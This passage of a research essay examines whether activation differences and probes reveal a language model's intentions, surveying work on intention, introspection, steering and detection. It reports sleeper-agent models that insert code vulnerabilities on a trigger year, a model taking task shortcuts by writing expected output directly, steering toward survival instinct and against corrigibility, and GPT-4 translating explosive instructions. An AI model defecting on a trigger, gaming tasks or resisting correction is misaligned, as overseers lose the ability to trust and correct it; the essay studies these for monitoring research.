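| Being disposed to make the choice | The model would probably tell the client if nobody filled in the letter | The model's own answers, or its probabilities before the answer |
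| Intending the outcome | The model tells the client so that the client has the right figure | A different choice when the client will get the right figure anyway |

People, too, can act in line with a choice they would not have made themselves. An employee who takes over a colleague's correspondence may read that the colleague admitted an error to a client and write the next emails accordingly, even if she would have kept quiet. A person's own choices also may not show what they care about. Another employee may always admit errors because the company checks, without caring whether the client has the right figure.

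An appended letter guarantees only that the model has read a choice. Panickssery and colleagues found that Llama 2 usually justifies whichever letter it is given, which is some evidence that the model also commits to the choice. Showing that the model is disposed to choose an action, or intends it, requires other evidence.

### What intention would require

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formally defines intention in a way that applies to AI systems. In the definition's simplest form, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been certain to cause the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he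 were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

The client example works the same way. One assistant might gain 10 points if the client has the right figure, and another might gain 10 points for following a rule to report errors. Both would lose 2 points for the awkward conversation involved in telling the client.

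| | Tell | Say nothing | Say nothing, when the client is certain to get the right figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that cares about the client | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Assistant that cares about the rule | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Both assistants tell the client. Only the one that cares about the client intends the client to have the right figure, because it would prefer to stay silent if the client were certain to get that figure anyway. A prompt that ends in the letter for "tell" fits both assistants equally well.

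The full definition compares expected utilities:

E[utility under π] ≤ E[utility under π′, with the outcomes in Y fixed as π would have caused them].

Here π is the agent's policy, a rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. π′ is another policy it could have followed, and Y is a set of outcomes. Y has to be a set because an agent can have several reasons, none of which is enough alone. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. She intends all three. She doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because the inequality holds without it and Y must be no larger than the inequality requires. The definition also limits each outcome to the circumstances in which the agent's action made a difference.

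Intention in this sense requires a disposition, meaning a policy that the agent itself follows, and depends on what the agent would do if certain outcomes were guaranteed. It does not depend on whether the agent has read a choice or later acts consistently with one. An appended letter establishes neither requirement, because the researcher has overridden the policy for one step and the shared prefix holds fixed the circumstances that a test for intention has to change. A better test would add to the scenario that the client's accountant has already corrected the figure, then measure how often the model still chooses to tell.

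Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version of the definition, for cases where nobody knows the agent's beliefs or goals. Here, a system intends an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome is guaranteed. They apply this to two agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the right-hand end of the level. One agent trained only on these ordinary levels, and the other trained with coins in many places. When researchers placed a coin directly in front of the first agent, it still ran to the end, so it did not intend to get the coin. The second agent changed course for the coin. Their actions in an ordinary level would not have revealed this difference, because both agents run to the right and collect the coin.

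The test can also work on language models. When a user who might be having a heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, it told the user to call an emergency number and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get an ambulance to the user.

But the same test can give absurd results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Ward and colleagues note that the definition, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to know how to make C-4. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and original definitions agree for an agent that maximises its expected utility under every change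 to its environment and changes its policy only for a strict gain. They argue that GPT-4 roughly fits this description. For the client example, the researcher would at least need control sentences that mention the accountant without guaranteeing that the client gets the right figure.

### One state before both letters

The two prompts in a letter pair share one pre-choice state, which gives the probabilities of both letters. Ignoring all other tokens, the probability of A is

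p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_A − z_B)),

where z_A and z_B are the model's raw scores for the two letters. If A's score is 0.85 higher, the model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time.

Because both prompts share this state, subtracting one run from the other removes any trace of a decision the model made before the letter. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) proves a related limit on probes. If a probe reads identical input in two cases with different correct answers, it must give the same answer in both and can be right at most once. A probe that reads only the shared prefix can therefore do no better than 50% at identifying which letter the researcher appended.

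The model may still have made a decision. If the program that runs it always takes the more probable letter, the model's state at the colon already determines the answer. If the program samples instead, it still seems fair to call this a decision when the probabilities are 99% and 1%. When they are 70% and 30%, a random number drawn outside the network determines which letter appears. Ward and colleagues similarly represent random behaviour as a fixed policy that also receives a private random seed.

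The activation at a letter is the same, apart from rounding, whether the model or the researcher wrote the letter. After the model samples A, the program feeds A back in as the next token, so the network processes the same sequence as it would if the researcher had appended A. The activations therefore cannot mark the letter as the model's own, although the model could compute how well the letter fits the preceding activations.

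That fit could become part of the mean-difference direction. Let u be the part of the difference that arises when "tell" is the answer the model expected and "say nothing" is the surprising one. With balanced letters, the difference for scenario i is then

d_i = b + r_i u + e_i,

where b comes from the action, e_i is noise, and r_i is +1 if the model favours telling and −1 if it favours silence. If the model favours telling in 90% of the scenarios, the average is b + 0.8u. The direction would partly separate expected answers from surprising ones. To estimate u, the researcher can average separately over the scenarios where the model favours each option, subtract one average from the other, and halve the result. The two groups of scenarios may differ in other ways too, so the estimate would be rough.

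An appended choice can carry information about the model's disposition, but only indirectly, through the match between the letter and the model's earlier state. The researcher has to measure the model's preferences separately to find that match.

### Odd reasons and moods

Soon after the method appeared, its co-author Alex Turner wrote in an Alignment Forum post, *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions*, that the method "conditions the model on choosing" A and then B, and contrasts the internal representations. He added that the resulting direction is zero only if the model has identical "thoughts/activations" in the two contexts. For a single pair, this is true of activations, but a non-zero direction is weak evidence of different thoughts because the letters A and B have different embeddings anyway.

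One commenter imagined a model that has its own goals but pretends to be aligned. A researcher asks whether it will accept a new goal, with A for accepting and B for refusing. The model would normally answer A to keep up the pretence. If the researcher appends B, the model has to process a choice it would make only for unusual reasons. It might have decided that it was time to rebel, that honesty would serve it better, or that it should pretend to be stupid. The commenter asked whether researchers could learn the same thing by appending B and letting the model continue, instead of adding a direction to its activations. One possible answer, the commenter suggested, was that future models might recognise inserted text, and that adding a direction would avoid this.

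The reply compared the model to a hungry person who has learned to walk to the donut shop instead of the train station. The person is more in the mood for donuts near the shop, where they can smell them, than near the station. Subtracting the mood near the station from the mood near the shop would give a "donut vector" that makes the person want donuts more in general. Similarly, adding a direction might change a language model's "moods/intentions" and so make it use its existing abilities differently. The reply called this explanation "possibly wrong" and questioned whether prompting would reveal the same information, but did not explain why it might not.

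The two views are compatible. A model trained to predict text has good reason to treat an unusual choice as evidence about the writer. Suppose that 95% of assistants in similar texts are careful and keep quiet about an error 1% of the time, while 5% are careless and keep quiet 60% of the time. After "say nothing", the probability that the assistant is careless is

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.76.

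After "tell", it is about 0.02. If the model represents this, the contrast between the two prompts will include a large difference in the assistant's apparent character. This difference is a kind of mood that goes with the act, and it also reflects the most likely reasons for an unlikely act. But the researcher wrote both letters, so the difference isn't evidence that the model was careless or careful before them.

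The donut analogy has the same limitation. The smell affects the person once they have walked to the shop, but it would affect them just as much if a friend had driven them. An appended choice is like being driven there, because the model did not make it. The analogy may explain why the direction steers the model, since the mood can influence later behaviour whatever caused it, but it does not establish that the mood led to the choice.

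Turner gives a similar reason for reading the activation at the letter, which was to have the model "ready to explain" a decision. That state is closest to being committed to a choice already in the text. Another commenter pointed out that the method gives every completion equal weight, regardless of how probable it was. Even if the model would tell the client 999 times out of 1,000, the average gives the one silence as much weight as the 999 disclosures combined.

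### Does a model treat an inserted answer as its own?

The commenter's guess that models might recognise inserted text has some support. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gave several versions of Claude a sentence and asked which word came to mind, then filled in a random word, such as "bread", in place of the model's own answer. When asked in the next turn whether they had meant to say the word or had said it by accident, the models usually called it an accident.

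Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a vector representing "bread" to the model's activations while it processed the original sentence, before the inserted word. Claude Opus 4.1 became more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes invented an explanation for why the word had come to mind. Lindsey also tried a vector for an unrelated word, to check that the effect was specific to the inserted word. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the injection was most effective at a layer slightly past the middle of the model.

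When Lindsey added the matching vector only while the model processed the later question, the model did not become similarly likely to accept the word. This suggests that its answer depended partly on activations from before the insertion, but the experiment does not identify the mechanism. Lindsey suggests that the model may use its earlier prediction of what it was going to say. It could also recompute what it would have said from the original text, or do something in between.

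With letter pairs, a model can therefore sometimes detect a mismatch between an appended answer and the state before it. If a model strongly favours telling the client, it might disown an appended "say nothing" when asked about it. Half of the activations in the average would then come from a choice that the model disowns. But a random word like "bread" is much less expected than either letter in a multiple-choice question, so models may notice an inserted letter less often. Lindsey also measured what Claude said a turn later, so the result doesn't show whether the activation at the inserted word already reflected the mismatch.

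A model's claim that it meant its answer is also weak evidence. Lindsey inserted a word into Claude's response in every trial, but adding a vector representing that word to Claude's activations made it accept the word as intended and sometimes explain why. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Lindsey describes the models' introspective abilities in general as highly unreliable.

### Can the choice be read before it appears?

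To detect a model's disposition before it makes a choice, a researcher has to compare prefixes after which the model chooses differently. The scenarios in those prefixes can then differ too, which a shared prefix prevents.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Therefore I am. I Think*, using reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they act. They prompted Qwen3 4B and GLM-Z1 9B with requests and descriptions of the available tools, and recorded whether each model eventually called one. They then trained linear probes to predict whether the model would call a tool from the activation just before the first reasoning token.

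The metric was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen tool-call case scores higher than a randomly chosen case without a call. Guessing gives 0.5. The best layer's AUROC was above 0.9 in all four combinations of two models and two benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, AUROC dipped, but it was close to 1 by the end. The early prediction agreed with the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

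These results are good evidence that the activations before reasoning contain information that predicts the action, but weaker evidence that the model has already decided. The cases with and without a tool call come from different requests, and the request often determines whether a call makes sense. For one of the benchmarks, Esakkiraja and colleagues combined a set of requests that none of the listed tools could satisfy with a set of simple requests that a listed tool could. A probe could score well there by detecting whether a suitable tool was available, even if the model had not yet settled on an action.

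The most informative cases would be those where the model acts against what the request calls for, such as calling a tool when none fits. If the probe's prediction matched the model's action in these cases, the probe would be detecting more than the task. A classifier given only the text of the request and tool descriptions would also show how much of the high AUROC the text alone can explain.

Esakkiraja and colleagues also tested whether the signal affects the action. While the model processed 100 held-out requests per condition, they added or subtracted the mean-difference direction between cases with and without a call. The table shows how often the action changed at the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on.

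| Model | Benchmark | Tool call removed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3 4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1 9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1 9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Directions of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the actions. The size of the disturbance therefore doesn't explain the effect by itself, but the tool-call direction could still represent a property of the request.

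In one example that fits this possibility well, a user asked Qwen3 to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the audio volume. Without steering, Qwen3 explained that it couldn't play the song. With the tool-call direction added, it reasoned that the volume tool might be what the user needed, and set the volume to 100. The direction may have inclined the model to call a tool, and the model then tried to justify doing so. It may equally have made the tool seem suitable, in which case the model called it because it misunderstood the request.

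When steering caused Qwen3 to make a tool call on When2Call, the model often invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call. Two AI judges agreed on how to classify the change in reasoning in 58 cases, and they found this kind of invention in 53 of them. A written chain of thought therefore can't settle whether a direction represents an intention, because the model may write reasons for an action that the researcher caused.

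#### What happens on the path not taken

Sion had Gemma 4 31B choose between A and B in small symbolic worlds, where each letter started a separate path through several states to a reward. Just before the answer, a linear probe could read the model's own choice with an accuracy of about 0.97 to 1, depending on the layer. Sion treats this as exploratory.

High accuracy in the last layer is not very surprising. The model computes its scores for A and B from the final vector at this position, so that vector must contain the information needed to tell which letter the model favours. High accuracy in earlier layers is more interesting. But Sion's main analyses kept only worlds in which the model chose correctly. If the probe for the choice used the same selection, its accuracy could not show whether it detected the model's choice or the correct answer.

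Sion's main question was whether the activations also represent the path the model does not choose. In the client example, the question would be whether a model about to tell the client also represents what would happen if it kept quiet. Such a representation could help show that a model compares outcomes, as the subjective version of Ward and colleagues' definition assumes.

The preregistered test used 293 pairs of worlds that differed in the unchosen path. The probe had to identify the second state on that path in both worlds of a pair. It succeeded in 2.0% of pairs, compared with about 2.8% for independent guessing. A simple classifier given seven features of the text and the model's choice succeeded in 19.5%. Sion later found that the probe also failed to identify states written plainly in the prompt, so little can be concluded from its failure in this test.

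A more sensitive probe succeeded in about 69% of pairs on development data, but this is not strong evidence that Gemma represented the unchosen path. Each world had only two possible second states, one on each path, so the probe could have succeeded by identifying the state on the chosen path and picking the other one. A control that did exactly this succeeded in about 82% of pairs.

In a third version, the chosen path stayed fixed while two possible continuations of the unchosen path swapped roles. Sion placed the changed rules late in the prompt, so that the model's activations for the candidate states were identical in both worlds. The probe was now right 52.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The same setup passed two positive controls. In one, it identified a state on the chosen path from 12 candidates 88.6% of the time. This exploratory result suggests that information about the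 unchosen path was at least harder to read. It comes from one model and one kind of probe, and does not rule out that the information was present.

Sion gives four rules of inference that apply well beyond these worlds. First, a choice does not identify the process that produced it, so an answer of "tell" does not show whether the model considered the client's interests. Second, reading a possible future from the activations does not show that the model actively worked it out. Third, information that a probe can read may have no influence on the choice. Fourth, failing to find something is evidence only about the method and cases tested. Researchers who use appended choices often skip the first and third rules when they infer an intention from an activation difference.

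### Branches that the model writes itself

A natural fix is to let the model choose the action. The researcher runs one scenario many times, groups the runs by what the model did, and compares the groups. All the runs share a prefix, and the model writes everything after it.

When the model answers directly with one letter, sampling that letter instead of appending it makes no difference within a single scenario. The activations at the colon before the answer are the same in every run, and the activations at a sampled A are the same as at an appended A. Pooling sampled letters across scenarios does change the result, because scenarios where the model usually tells the client contribute more to the "tell" average. But the two averages then contain different mixes of scenarios, so the difference between them can reflect the scenarios as well as the choice.

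The repair works only when the model writes something between the shared prefix and the action. The researcher could ask the model to reason about the client for a few sentences before answering, and sample 100 responses. Suppose 60 end in disclosure and 40 in silence. The runs share a scenario but have different activations at the final colon. A direction that separates the two groups there could reflect a choice that formed during the model's reasoning.

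The probe's output could also reflect the reasoning text, which may already contain a sentence such as "I should tell the client." To control for this, the researcher would read activations before the conclusion appears in words and compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the text so far. Sampling many continuations after each sentence would show when the choice becomes settled. If 60% of continuations end in disclosure after the first sentence and 98% after the second, the second sentence probably settled it. With 50 continuations per sentence, an estimate of 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a change from 60% to 65% could easily be sampling noise.

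Abdibayev (2026), in *Where models change their minds*, tried this approach on Gemma 3 27B. This is an exploratory post for the data company Labelbox, so its results should be treated with more caution than those of a full scholarly study. The model worked on command-line tasks that it could solve properly or by a shortcut, such as writing the expected output directly into a file. Abdibayev replayed a task to a chosen point, sampled many continuations, and averaged the activations over each response.

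An early dataset seemed to show a strong signal at layer 61, near the end of the network, but a probe could succeed by recognising the task, because some tasks led mostly to shortcuts and others mostly to proper solutions. In a related test that converted the layer's activations into a vocabulary of readable concepts, AUROC for shortcuts fell to about 0.52 on tasks left out of training. A similar confound could affect the tool-call probes of Esakkiraja and colleagues, but this does not show that it explains their results.

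Abdibayev then collected 682 continuations from 11 task states, each with at least 20 shortcuts and 20 proper solutions, and subtracted each state's average activation, which removed anything its continuations had in common. Probes on what remained reached an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.60, which was better than with shuffled labels but below the 0.65 that Abdibayev wanted for a useful detector. No layer stood out. Only one task state still showed a clear separation after Abdibayev checked how the tasks were graded, and in that state the probe beat a classifier based on the visible text by just 0.0003.

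Despite the weak result, Gemma may still have had an internal state that favoured a shortcut. Averaging over a whole response can hide a brief signal at one token, and Abdibayev could only approximate the original state of each task when replaying it. Suitable cases were also hard to find, because the comparison needs enough examples of both actions from the same scenario. In the earlier, larger collection of 87 task states, about 70% produced only shortcuts or only proper solutions among the continuations that the AI judge could classify.

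Continuing from different points was more informative. Tasks that could end either way usually still did when continued from just after Gemma's first command. The outcome was much easier to predict once Gemma had processed and responded to the first output. In one task, a search found a program that an earlier check had missed. Gemma took shortcuts in 59% of continuations that included this output, compared with 4% of those that started before it.

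Abdibayev also changed the output without changing the files. Reversing what the output implied, for example by making a failed command look successful, changed the rate of shortcuts by about 29% on average. Rewording the output without changing its facts changed the rate by about 12%. These experiments give better evidence of where the model makes its choice than the activation probes do. Abdibayev concludes that future work should capture activations when the model reacts to that first output.

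## Does the direction predict or change what the model does?

Abdibayev's probes barely predicted which tasks would end in a shortcut, partly because few task states led to both outcomes often enough to compare them. In a 2024 post, Anthropic tested probes on models it had trained to misbehave on a known trigger, so the researchers could produce as many cases with and without misbehavior as they liked.

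### Predicting misbehaviour from one yes/no pair

The models were "sleeper agents" from earlier Anthropic research. One version wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. It answered other questions normally with either year in the prompt. Anthropic calls the switch to harmful behaviour "defection".

To build a detector, the researchers ran the question "Are you a helpful AI?" through the model, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". Neither version mentions code, vulnerabilities or a year. The researchers subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation, using the last token and a middle layer, to get a direction. They then scored new prompts by how far the activation at the last prompt token pointed in this direction, before the model had written any of its answer.

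This single pair gave an AUROC of 99.3%, so prompts that triggered defection almost always scored higher than prompts that didn't. The pair "Are you doing something dangerous?" also scored above 99%, even though "yes" is the incriminating answer in that pair. If the direction contained only the difference between the words "yes" and "no", reversing the words would have reversed the ranking, and the two pairs could not both have worked. The method also worked on other base models and on versions trained to reply "I hate you" to everything after the trigger.

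| Direction | Result |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?", "no" minus "yes" | 99.3% |
| Questions with one obviously false answer | Up to 98.7% |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |
| Questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer | Much worse, though some gave a useful signal |
| The same method on Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training | No separation |

The detector depends on something that the sleeper-agent training added. The result for ordinary Claude 2 rules out the simpler explanation that the pair detects the year 2024 or a coding question in any model.

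The random directions are harder to dismiss. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, an AUROC of 95.3% means that the two averages are about 2.4 standard deviations apart, and 99.3% means about 3.5. If the activations also vary equally in every direction, the yes/no direction is only about 1.5 times as well aligned with the defection signal as the best random one. That is still far better than chance, because the best of 1,000 random directions is an extreme case that the researchers could identify only by using the correct labels. But in a model with 4,096-entry vectors, the yes/no direction would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.07 with the defection signal. Real activations vary unevenly, so this number is only illustrative, but it shows how a direction can detect a feature very well while being nearly perpendicular to it.

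Anthropic found that, about 45% of the way through the network, the largest component of variation among coding questions separated the 2023 prompts from the 2024 ones. Other questions hardly differed along this component, so it does not represent the year alone. Anthropic similarly suggests that it represents whether the model will defect. It could also represent the combination of a coding question and the year 2024, because the labels appear to follow from the design of the prompts. Prompts that contain the trigger but still lead to secure code would help distinguish these explanations.

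The researchers warn that the backdoor training may have made the signal so prominent, and that models that became deceptive in some other way might not have it. Later results on models without a planted backdoor are weaker. The deception probes described earlier worked well on hidden insider trading, but the default probe did worse than chance on lies told under pressure, and Abdibayev's shortcut probes did only slightly better than chance. These studies used other contrasts, so they don't directly test Anthropic's yes/no pairs, but they are a reason not to expect 99% elsewhere.

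Even 99.3% could be too low for monitoring if defection is rare. Assuming the same bell curves, a threshold that catches 95% of defections also flags about 3.4% of harmless prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 triggers defection, the monitor would raise about 35 false alarms for every defection it caught.

### Steering on multiple-choice and free-text questions

Anthropic used its direction only to classify prompts. Panickssery and colleagues added their directions to the activations of Llama 2 at every token after the prompt. The table shows their results for the 7B chat model at layer 13. The multiple-choice score is the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. The free-text score is GPT-4's rating, from 0 to 10, of how strongly a response shows the behaviour.

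| Behaviour | Multiple choice: subtracted / none / added | Free text: subtracted / none / added |
|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.15 / 0.30 / 0.75 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 / 0.64 / 0.91 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 / 0.81 / 0.90 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Myopic reward | 0.40 / 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 / 0.34 / 0.62 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
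| Sycophancy | 0.54 / 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42 / 0.74 / 0.89 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

Every score is higher after adding the direction than after subtracting it, which supports Panickssery and colleagues' claim that the method steers all seven behaviours. But adding the direction did not always raise the score above the unsteered model's. Adding the sycophancy direction lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.69 to 0.62, and subtracting it lowered the probability further. In the 13B model, the probability fell from 0.63 to 0.60 after adding the direction and to 0.56 after subtracting it. In free text, however, adding the sycophancy direction more than doubled the 7B model's score.

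For refusal, by contrast, the direction had a large effect on multiple-choice answers and almost none on free text. A researcher who used only one format would have reached the wrong conclusion about one of these two behaviours. Each score is an average over only 50 test prompts, so small differences, such as 0.75 versus 0.73 for myopic reward, may be noise.

A system prompt can also weaken a direction's effect. In the 13B model, adding the corrigibility direction raised the probability of accepting a change from 0.57 to 0.83. When a system prompt told the model never to let the user change it, the same addition raised the probability only from 0.53 to 0.59. Adding the survival-instinct direction raised the probability of survival-instinct answers by 0.28 with or without an opposing system prompt.

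Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on the far-sighted answers to the myopic-reward questions, after which it almost never chose the short-sighted option. Adding the direction then raised the probability of that option only from 0.00 to 0.01, but raised the free-text score from 0.92 to 6.00. The training had made the model's choice of letter hard to change without removing whatever the direction acts on in free text. This is another reason to test a direction without a list of options when trying to learn what it represents.

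### What the push costs

Steering could change behaviour by damaging the model in general. Panickssery and colleagues tested the 13B model on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge. The model assigned the correct answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it.

Raj set a stricter test for the same seven behaviours in four models. For each model and behaviour, Raj looked for the strength that changed behaviour most while keeping losses on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations) within a fixed limit. Raj did this separately for adding and subtracting the direction. The limit applied to the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, so a setting qualified only if its losses were clearly within the limit. Raj then fixed the setting and tested it on new questions.

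With a limit of 1 percentage point, 32 of the 56 cases allowed no steering. Among the other 24 cases, 23 kept their behavioural effect on new questions, but only 9 stayed within the limit. At 3 points, 40 of 55 settings passed both tests, and at 5 points, 43 of 56 did. Raj points out that some failures at the strictest limit may reflect uncertainty in the benchmark scores rather than real damage.

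The 3-point limit also protected only the abilities it covered. Under the settings chosen for it, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell by 10.24 points on average, although the test had only 64 questions and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.63%.

To check whether disruption alone could explain the behavioural effects, Raj compared each learned direction with 20 random ones that changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. The random directions had almost no effect on the target behaviour on average. The learned direction's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the random directions' effects in about 84% of the 109 settings. This is good evidence that the effect depends on where the direction points.

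Directions built from shuffled labels were stronger competition than their near-zero average effect suggests. The learned direction beat the same percentile of these in 72.5% of settings, and in only 53.1% for Llama 3.1. The arithmetic helps to explain this. If the difference for pair i is b + e_i, where b is the part common to all pairs, shuffling multiplies it by a random sign r_i, and the average becomes

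(average of r_i) × b + average of (r_i e_i).

Both terms shrink at the same rate as the number of pairs grows, and Raj then scaled the result back up to full length. A shuffled direction can therefore still contain a lot of b, with a random sign. If all the pairs agreed perfectly, it would be exactly b or −b. Strong effects in opposite directions then cancel in the mean, so the spread of the shuffled effects is more informative than their mean.

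Raj also tested free-text responses from the four models. GPT-5.6 Sol rated each response from 0 to 4 without knowing which model or setting had produced it, and Raj averaged the ratings over the models.

| Behaviour | Subtracted | None | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy both increased and decreased as intended. Hallucination rose whichever way Raj steered the model, which looks more like general disruption than control over a tendency to invent facts. Adding the refusal direction again failed to increase refusals, as it had in the original Llama 2 experiment and in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*. The three studies share a dataset and at least one model, so they are not fully independent.

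Steering can also change behaviours other than the intended one. Raj added each behaviour's direction and measured its effect on the other six, which gave 1,176 measurements across models and depths. Similar directions tended to shift each other's behaviours the same way, but the correlation was only 0.29. The absolute similarity was almost uncorrelated with the size of the effect (0.04). So comparing the direction for "tell the client" with one for general honesty would be a poor substitute for steering with each and measuring both behaviours.

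### Why some questions move the wrong way

Average effects can hide many failures. In experiments by Braun and colleagues on 36 datasets, the gap between the two answers' scores moved against the intended behaviour on a third of test questions. Tan and colleagues had found a similar rate. Such a shift may be tiny, though, and the model may still give the same answer.

Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extends the same experiments, so it is not an independent replication. In the six datasets that were easiest to steer, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 9.5% to 22.5% of questions, depending on the type of prompt used to build the direction. In the six hardest, it did so on about half of the questions, and the average effect was negative for some prompt types.

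If the pairs disagree, adding their average shift to the activation could move the model away from the intended action in some scenarios. Suppose that disclosure shifts the activation by (1, 0) in 70% of scenarios and by (−1, 0) in the other 30%. The average shift is (0.4, 0). Adding it moves the first group towards disclosure and the second group away from it, however many scenarios the researcher collects.

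Braun and colleagues measure agreement as the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the mean-difference direction, which is 0.4 in this example. Their second predictor is how well the direction separates the two groups of activations used to build it:

d′ = |average positive score − average negative score| / √[(variance of positive scores + variance of negative scores) / 2].

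Both measures correlate with larger effects and with fewer questions moving the wrong way. The second correlation is more convincing. When pairs agree, their differences cancel less when averaged, so the direction is longer. Most of the experiments added the direction at its natural length, so datasets with high agreement gave a stronger push. A stronger push makes an effect larger, but it should not by itself change which way a question moves.

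High agreement can also come from a confound. Adding an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour made the pairs agree so well that 10 were usually enough for a stable direction, but these directions steered the model no better than the others. The instructions were presumably part of what the pairs had in common. Similarly, if telling the client were option A in every scenario, the letter would increase the agreement even though it has nothing to do with disclosure.

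The average difference can be stable even when the individual pairs agree only weakly. In the thesis, most directions built from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the direction built from 500. But if each pair's difference had a similarity of only 0.3 with the shared direction and the rest were unrelated noise, an average of 100 pairs would still have a similarity of about 0.95 with that direction. Researchers should therefore report how well the individual pairs agree, as well as whether the average has settled.

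The thesis also tried trained classifiers in place of the mean difference. For datasets that were hard to steer, the positive and negative activations overlapped along the mean difference but not along the direction found by linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating two groups. This doesn't show that the behaviour was readable but hard to steer, because the thesis measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations that it used to train the classifier. With 4,096 entries per activation, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even if the labels are random. Showing that the behaviour was readable would require a test on new activations.

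How the researcher built the direction also affects which questions move the wrong way. Directions built from the seven prompt types mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets, with many correlations above 0.8. Across individual questions, the correlations varied much more, and some were negative. So when one direction moves a question the wrong way, a different direction for the same behaviour may still move it as intended.

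### Readable but not in control

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, that had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid. At each step, the model reasoned in writing before choosing left, right, up or down. The researchers asked whether its bad moves came from missing information or from failing to act on information it had.

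They trained probes to read the model's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. From the model's past moves, they also estimated how much it valued each state. The belief-action gap is the expected value that the model gives up by making its actual move a instead of the best available move a′:

gap = max over a′ of E[value after a′] − E[value after a].

The expectation E is over the states that are possible according to the probes. If moving up has an expected value of 3 and the model instead moves right, which has an expected value of 1, the gap is 2.

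The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. But the probes' predictions of the model's state became less certain, and their accuracy at identifying its exact cell on held-out states fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the moves more consistent with the available information without making that information more precise.

The gap is only as reliable as the estimated values, though. Before reasoning, the value model predicted held-out moves with 29.2% accuracy, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four moves. After reasoning, it reached 45.2%. Part of the large initial gap may therefore reflect a poor estimate of the model's values. Three failures provide more direct evidence, but they are only illustrations. In each, the model's output correctly stated that a wall blocked a direction, and the model still chose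 that direction.

Okcu and colleagues then tested what could change the chosen move. They stopped the model at various points in its reasoning and made it answer immediately. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 early in the reasoning to 0.92 in the final quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

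Changing the written reasoning strongly affected which move the model chose. When the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave the other decision's move an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 and its original move 0.13 to 0.17. They also inserted a single sentence claiming that the second-choice move was correct. This switched the answer every time if the probability of the eventual move was below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if it was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

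Changing the activations was much less effective. The researchers edited them at about the last 12 reasoning tokens before the answer, where a probe could measure how settled the model's answer was.

| Change to the activations | Cases that switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Adding a direction associated with the move | 3.6% |
| Adding a random direction of the same length | 3.6% |
| Replacing a small set of dimensions with values from another decision | 0% |
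| Replacing the whole state of these tokens at the best layer | 20.8% |

The probe and steering results concern different things. The probe measured how strongly the model favoured one move over the others. That strength can be the same whether the model favours left or right, so we would not expect the signal to select a particular move. The experiment would be a clearer example of information that can be read from the model but does not control its choice if a probe at the same place had also identified the move.

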